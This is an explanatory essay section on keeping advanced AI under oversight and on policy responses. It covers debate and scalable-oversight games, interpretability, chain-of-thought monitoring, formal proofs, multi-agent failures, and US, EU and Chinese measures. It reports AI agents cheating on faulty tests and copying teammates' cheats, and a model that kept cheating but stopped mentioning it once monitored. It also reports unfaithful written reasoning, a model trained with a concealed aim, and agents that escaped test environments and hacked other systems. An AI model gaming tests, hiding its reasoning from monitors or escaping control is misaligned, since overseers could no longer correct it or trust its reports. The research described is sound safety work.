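Debate is one way for people to judge an AI that knows more than they do. Two copies of the AI argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Each copy is meant to expose the other's false claims, including ones the judge would have missed.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters had read and could quote, but the judges had not read. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Weaker AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks and found that debate still helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the debaters were only better at reasoning,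 which is closer to the situation of a grid engineer who can see all the data but cannot follow the software's decision.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

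chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G is the overseer's rating and H is the opponent's. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots. The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

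| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

None of the four overseers could be relied on at this gap. Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin.

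The estimates come from lines fitted to many games, not from trials at this exact gap, and the models are now old. Playing an escaped AI in a story is also much easier than escaping. Some of the trends were more encouraging than the totals. In Mafia, greater general ability improved detection more than deception. In Debate, judges did better as they became more capable, but greater ability did not make debaters more persuasive. Backdoor Code looked worse for overseers, mainly because weak models often failed to write a working fault. Among the faults that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to spot.

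People might also use a chain of overseers, starting with an AI they trust, using it to check a slightly stronger one, and then using that one to check the next. Every check has to succeed, and a chain helps only with tasks that already favour the overseer. Suppose a game favours neither side, general ability carries over fully to it, and the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. A single check succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two checks across 200 points each succeed 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only about 6 percent of the time. If the game instead gives overseers an advantage of 800 points and the final system is 800 points stronger, a single check succeeds half the time, but a chain of four equal steps succeeds 88 percent of the time.

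Engels and colleagues also point out that a modest risk adds up when people have to take it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brought a 10 percent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of having lost it would reach about 50 percent after six or seven generations. That would take about 13 years if a new generation arrived every two years, but only about 20 months if one arrived every three months. For comparison, they cite an American safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

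There is little newer evidence. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's violations close to a chosen limit of 10 percent in two test settings. However, the method's guarantee assumes that someone learns after each step how much harm that step caused. Anthropic's agents found a much better way for a weak model to train a strong one, but it did not carry over cleanly to the company's large models.

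### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to find out how it reaches its answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used. The researchers said their tracing method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

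These tools can also reveal a hidden problem. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Regulators inspecting AI could reasonably ask for the same access as the successful teams. However, the teams knew there was something to find, which an ordinary inspector would not know.

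A probe is a simpler tool that learns to detect one idea from a network's internal activity. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used one to study why AI agents copy one another's cheating. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. This suggests that the label registered as permission, but the margins of error overlap and the model was small. A probe can also detect only what its designers thought to look for.

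Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. The agents in Vaid's experiments often wrote that they were copying a cheat because the team's records showed it had been acceptable. Vaid did not rely on these explanations, because written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

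Reading an AI's written reasoning can still catch a lot of misbehavior. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second AI could detect when a model cheated on programming tasks by reading the model's reasoning. When they also used the second AI's verdicts to train the model, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers may therefore have to avoid training models on judgments of their reasoning if they want that reasoning to remain informative. An engineer at the utility should take a suspicious reason seriously, but should not assume that a system is behaving well because its reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

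Interpretability and written reasoning help people notice some failures, and can help developers decide where to look next. Developers cannot yet use them to certify that a model has no hidden faults.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Until recently it was too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI reduces the work because a model can write the proof and a proof checker, a small and well-tested program, can confirm every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A very simple program can therefore control the work of a far more capable system, as long as that work is a proof.

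In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, used Claude to verify security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them.

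EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes at 239 points where data enters the libraries. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also fixed some bugs. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), so no person will read them all, but only the checker has to.

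The proofs establish only that a program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks, so an image library that always returned the wrong picture could pass. According to EconoTimes, the proofs apply to a mathematical model of one kind of chip running Linux, with each program doing one task at a time. Most servers use other chips and do many tasks at once. Faults could also remain in parts of the libraries that the original tests never reached.

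People still have to state what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is writing that statement and modelling the program correctly. They publish on the website of a company that sells verification expertise, but Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technique, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can have bugs. In mathematics, for example, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A checker would accept such a file if its proof was valid, even though the proof was of a different statement.

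Famous theorems are easier in this respect because their statements are short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem fits in one sentence, so people can confirm that Claude proved the right thing. They can do the same for Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, although Novaknown reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines and that nobody can explain why it works.

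A utility could write some of its rules just as exactly, such as a rule that the software must never reconnect a line that an engineer has marked as under repair. It could not do the same for "keep the town supplied at a fair price," because people disagree about what is fair. People can use proofs to enforce the limits they know how to state, but they still need tests, arguments and votes for the system's wider aims.

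### Faults that arise between systems

All the methods so far check one AI system or one program. Many companies now run AI agents in teams, and three studies from late 2026 found that a team can behave worse than its members do alone.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each brings the average to $1,445.

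A single agent running Anthropic's Mythos Preview usually favoured safety. A team of nine agents running the same model, with one manager and eight programmers, caught far fewer cases and scored 59 percentage points lower. The drop was about 35 points for the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

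Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each bystander in a crowd to expect someone else to help. Each AI programmer looked after its own part of the program. Fewer teams tested the whole program, and those that found a danger to patients were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the news results less well. Another AI judged the agents' behavior from their transcripts, which adds some uncertainty.

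Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in nearly every case. Human organisations use the same remedy, and applying it did not require understanding the model's internals. The study covered only Claude models.

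Agents that work for different people have a further problem, because they may have no common manager. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a separate agent for each person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they could not. With some models, most agents in the largest groups never did anything.

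Teams of agents often failed for reasons other than missing information. In a simulated clinic, callers gave facts about urgent patients over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases that Opus 5's agents got wrong, one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still did not get a timely appointment. Clear instructions raised the team's success rate from about 70 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single agent. In a setting where assistants placed group orders, the best fix was to have the ordering system block an agent from paying until it had read its messages. Each fix suited its own setting, so one that works in a clinic may not help agents manage a shared budget.

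Cheating can also spread through a group of AI agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could report the fault or cheat, though their instructions forbade cheating. Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped the spread. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw them still cheated.

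In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Over three more rounds, the share of cheaters grew from 11 percent to 30 percent, but to only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. These figures come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat, so cheating does not inevitably spread. In the networks, the cheating also stopped by itself when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule.

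A utility that owned all its agents could appoint one as team lead for safety, test the whole team together and act on warnings. It would have less power over a million household batteries, each run by an agent working for the household. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that develop on their own may not have a team lead. A regulator could require one as a condition of connecting to the grid, but this would be easier before the first million batteries were connected.

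## Would companies and governments slow down in time?

Limits on AI itself, like conditions for household batteries, are easier to set early. Brown and Duguid expect society to slow a dangerous technology in time, while people who warn about self-improving AI fear that society will act too late. By December 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for restraint, but the companies had not agreed on where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

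### Why a late limit may fail

A limit has to be in place before users depend on what it restricts. In the earlier model, switching off faulty software cost a lightly dependent utility $30 million and a heavily dependent one $720 million. A parliament could order the lightly dependent utility to switch off the software with little fuss, but voters would blame the parliament for the blackouts if it gave the heavily dependent one the same order.

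A limit also has to be in place before AI progress outruns lawmaking. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. A legislative committee might need longer than those five months just to finish its hearings.

Acting early could also do harm, because a limit could delay medicines and other benefits. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Governments lose little by training auditors or drafting an emergency power they never need, whereas a ban does some harm from its first day.

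### How company thresholds have worked

AI companies have set some thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, includes one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- The company observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
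- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company's models from mid-July had already crossed it, but agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Based on METR's public findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

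These views are closer than they sound, because Anthropic's figures and METR's both put the speed-up just under 2, with a wide margin of error. Such imprecise estimates cannot show whether a company's progress has doubled in speed, so the burden of proof matters more than the estimate. If Anthropic had to act only once it was sure of a doubling, progress might be well over twice as fast by then. A requirement to act as soon as it could not rule out a doubling would have forced it to act in the summer.

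Four days after METR published its findings, Anthropic released its next model, Claude Fable 5.2. METR's warning did not delay the release, but METR had called the risk from the July models low, so this does not show that the company ignored a danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a reason to disregard it. He also expects companies to respond to an obviously risky model even if it stays under the threshold. If he is right, the public depends on the company's judgement, and the written rule adds little protection.

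OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models because an agent had escaped a training environment, and it later said this came "at a real competitive cost." So a company can stop when something visibly goes wrong, but a utility whose engineers slowly forget how to run the grid has no such incident to react to.

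### Reporting, audits and speed limits

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and current laws either do not properly cover this use or do not specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues therefore start by proposing that companies tell governments and auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they supervise the AI. Companies would also report how they divide spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers, which economists need to know to estimate *r*.

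Outside evaluators could also test a system before the company uses it internally, or work inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Anthropic has offered some of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where computing power goes. The company also plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk staff. But they may not be able to publish what they find, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

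Chan and colleagues suggest measures that, unlike reports and audits, could slow development. Governments could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards, prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.39, nine doublings made the software 512 times as good in 17 months, with each doubling quicker than the last. A rule that allowed one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting pace, would stretch the same improvement to about 40 months, giving parliaments almost two more years.

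Chan and colleagues also recognize that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. A country that set a limit would need some way to check that others were keeping to theirs. Chan and colleagues recommend funding research on verification now, along with war games and agreements to share reports of incidents, because a state that feared a rival's sudden lead might threaten to attack first.

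### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep people in control while AI keeps improving. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

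The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of unfamiliar text. A score of 4 means the model does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain score.

A company could cheat by making its model worse at something that doesn't matter. Suppose a model always gives the correct fragment a one-in-four chance, for a perplexity of 4. If its developer made it give one in every hundred correct fragments a one-in-a-trillion chance, its perplexity would rise to about 5.2, although it would predict the other 99 as well as before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the cruder example of a very capable model that never writes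 the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. Auditors who could read the training code and data would probably catch this kind of cheating. They would find it harder to judge a company that had changed how it splits text into fragments, or had trained its model to do something other than predict the next one.

Perplexity also measures only the results of the initial training on text, not what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well on perplexity but had capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's published figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. A perplexity limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that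 progress. Initial training has improved quickly again since then, so a limit would restrict companies more today. However, Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the perplexity curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that a limit based on this measure would have drawbacks that other measures would need to offset. As Lorica summarises the reply, one drawback is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Another is that they could use the time to find better ways of training models.

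The limit would stop companies from making full use of those better methods, but not from storing them up. If software kept doubling in quality every 4.5 months, a company would have methods four times as good after nine months, and could use them all at once when the limit ended. A thief who stole them could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. They think it plausible that further training of existing models could already produce a superhuman AI researcher, which a perplexity limit would not prevent.

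They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even an imperfect limit would give people more time, and they could improve it. Kaplan's objections are likewise more about relying on perplexity alone than about using it at all. OpenAI and Anthropic would each benefit from a measure that restricts the other more, which is a good reason to let an outsider choose it.

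### Washington

The US government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

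Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Also in November, Casar named a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

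The other bill is Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reports that it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would not require model evaluators to be licensed, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

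Sanders and Casar would act before anyone has shown that a particular system is dangerous, so their bill would do needless harm if the danger never comes. Anthropic's draft avoids that problem but would probably fail if progress accelerated quickly. In the example with *r* at 1.39, the last three of the nine doublings take about two months in total, and a court case can easily last longer.

### Europe and China

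The European Union already has powers that the US Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €60 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.8 billion. It might accept that fine to stay ahead of its rivals, but losing the European market would cost it far more.

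The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can control what companies sell in Europe but not the internal research where self-improvement would happen.

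China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it weakens the argument that American restraint is pointless because China sees no danger.

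### Competition and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. In May 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the leaders, so a company that stopped for half a year could expect rivals to pass it and free models to catch up. This is why Pachocki could write that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer, even as OpenAI kept building. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A rule that applied to every company would let each one slow down with much less risk of falling behind.

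Companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they wrote that rule themselves, because the law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

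Pachocki's plan may carry less legal risk, because each company could adopt the limits on its own. But the subscribers treat public statements as evidence of a deal in their suit, so even that is uncertain. A law would be safer, because companies would not need to agree on limits among themselves.

### Which premises the measures would block

The five premises are that (1) AI improves AI, (2) it outperforms people at running complex systems, (3) people delegate those systems to it, (4) it makes the systems too complex for people to govern, and (5) it becomes too disruptive to withdraw.

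| Measure | Premise it would block |
|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | None, though they would show how far premise 1 already holds |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Slows 1 and 2 |
| Perplexity limit | Slows 2, and 1 only if research AI needs better initial training |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 1 and 2, within the United States |
| Casar's narrower ban | 1 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 1 or 2, for a single model, if the government wins in court |
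| EU powers | 3, for a model the Commission keeps off the European market |
| White House accord | None, because companies can ignore it |
| China's planned standards | Depends on what they require |

Nothing in the table blocks premises 4 or 5. Even if every country banned recursive self-improvement, the utility could still hand control of its grid to AI it can buy today, let its engineers retire and scrap the old control software. A slower pace would give its regulator more years to notice, but that would help only if the regulator used the time.

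Chan and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they propose emergency plans for a loss of control, and AI tools that citizens could use to contest unlawful decisions. The sector safeguards, such as trading halts, separate interlocks and paid-for backups, act directly on dependence. A financial or energy regulator could require more of them without waiting for AI companies to agree on a limit. Such rules would also have to come early, while there are still engineers who can run the backups.
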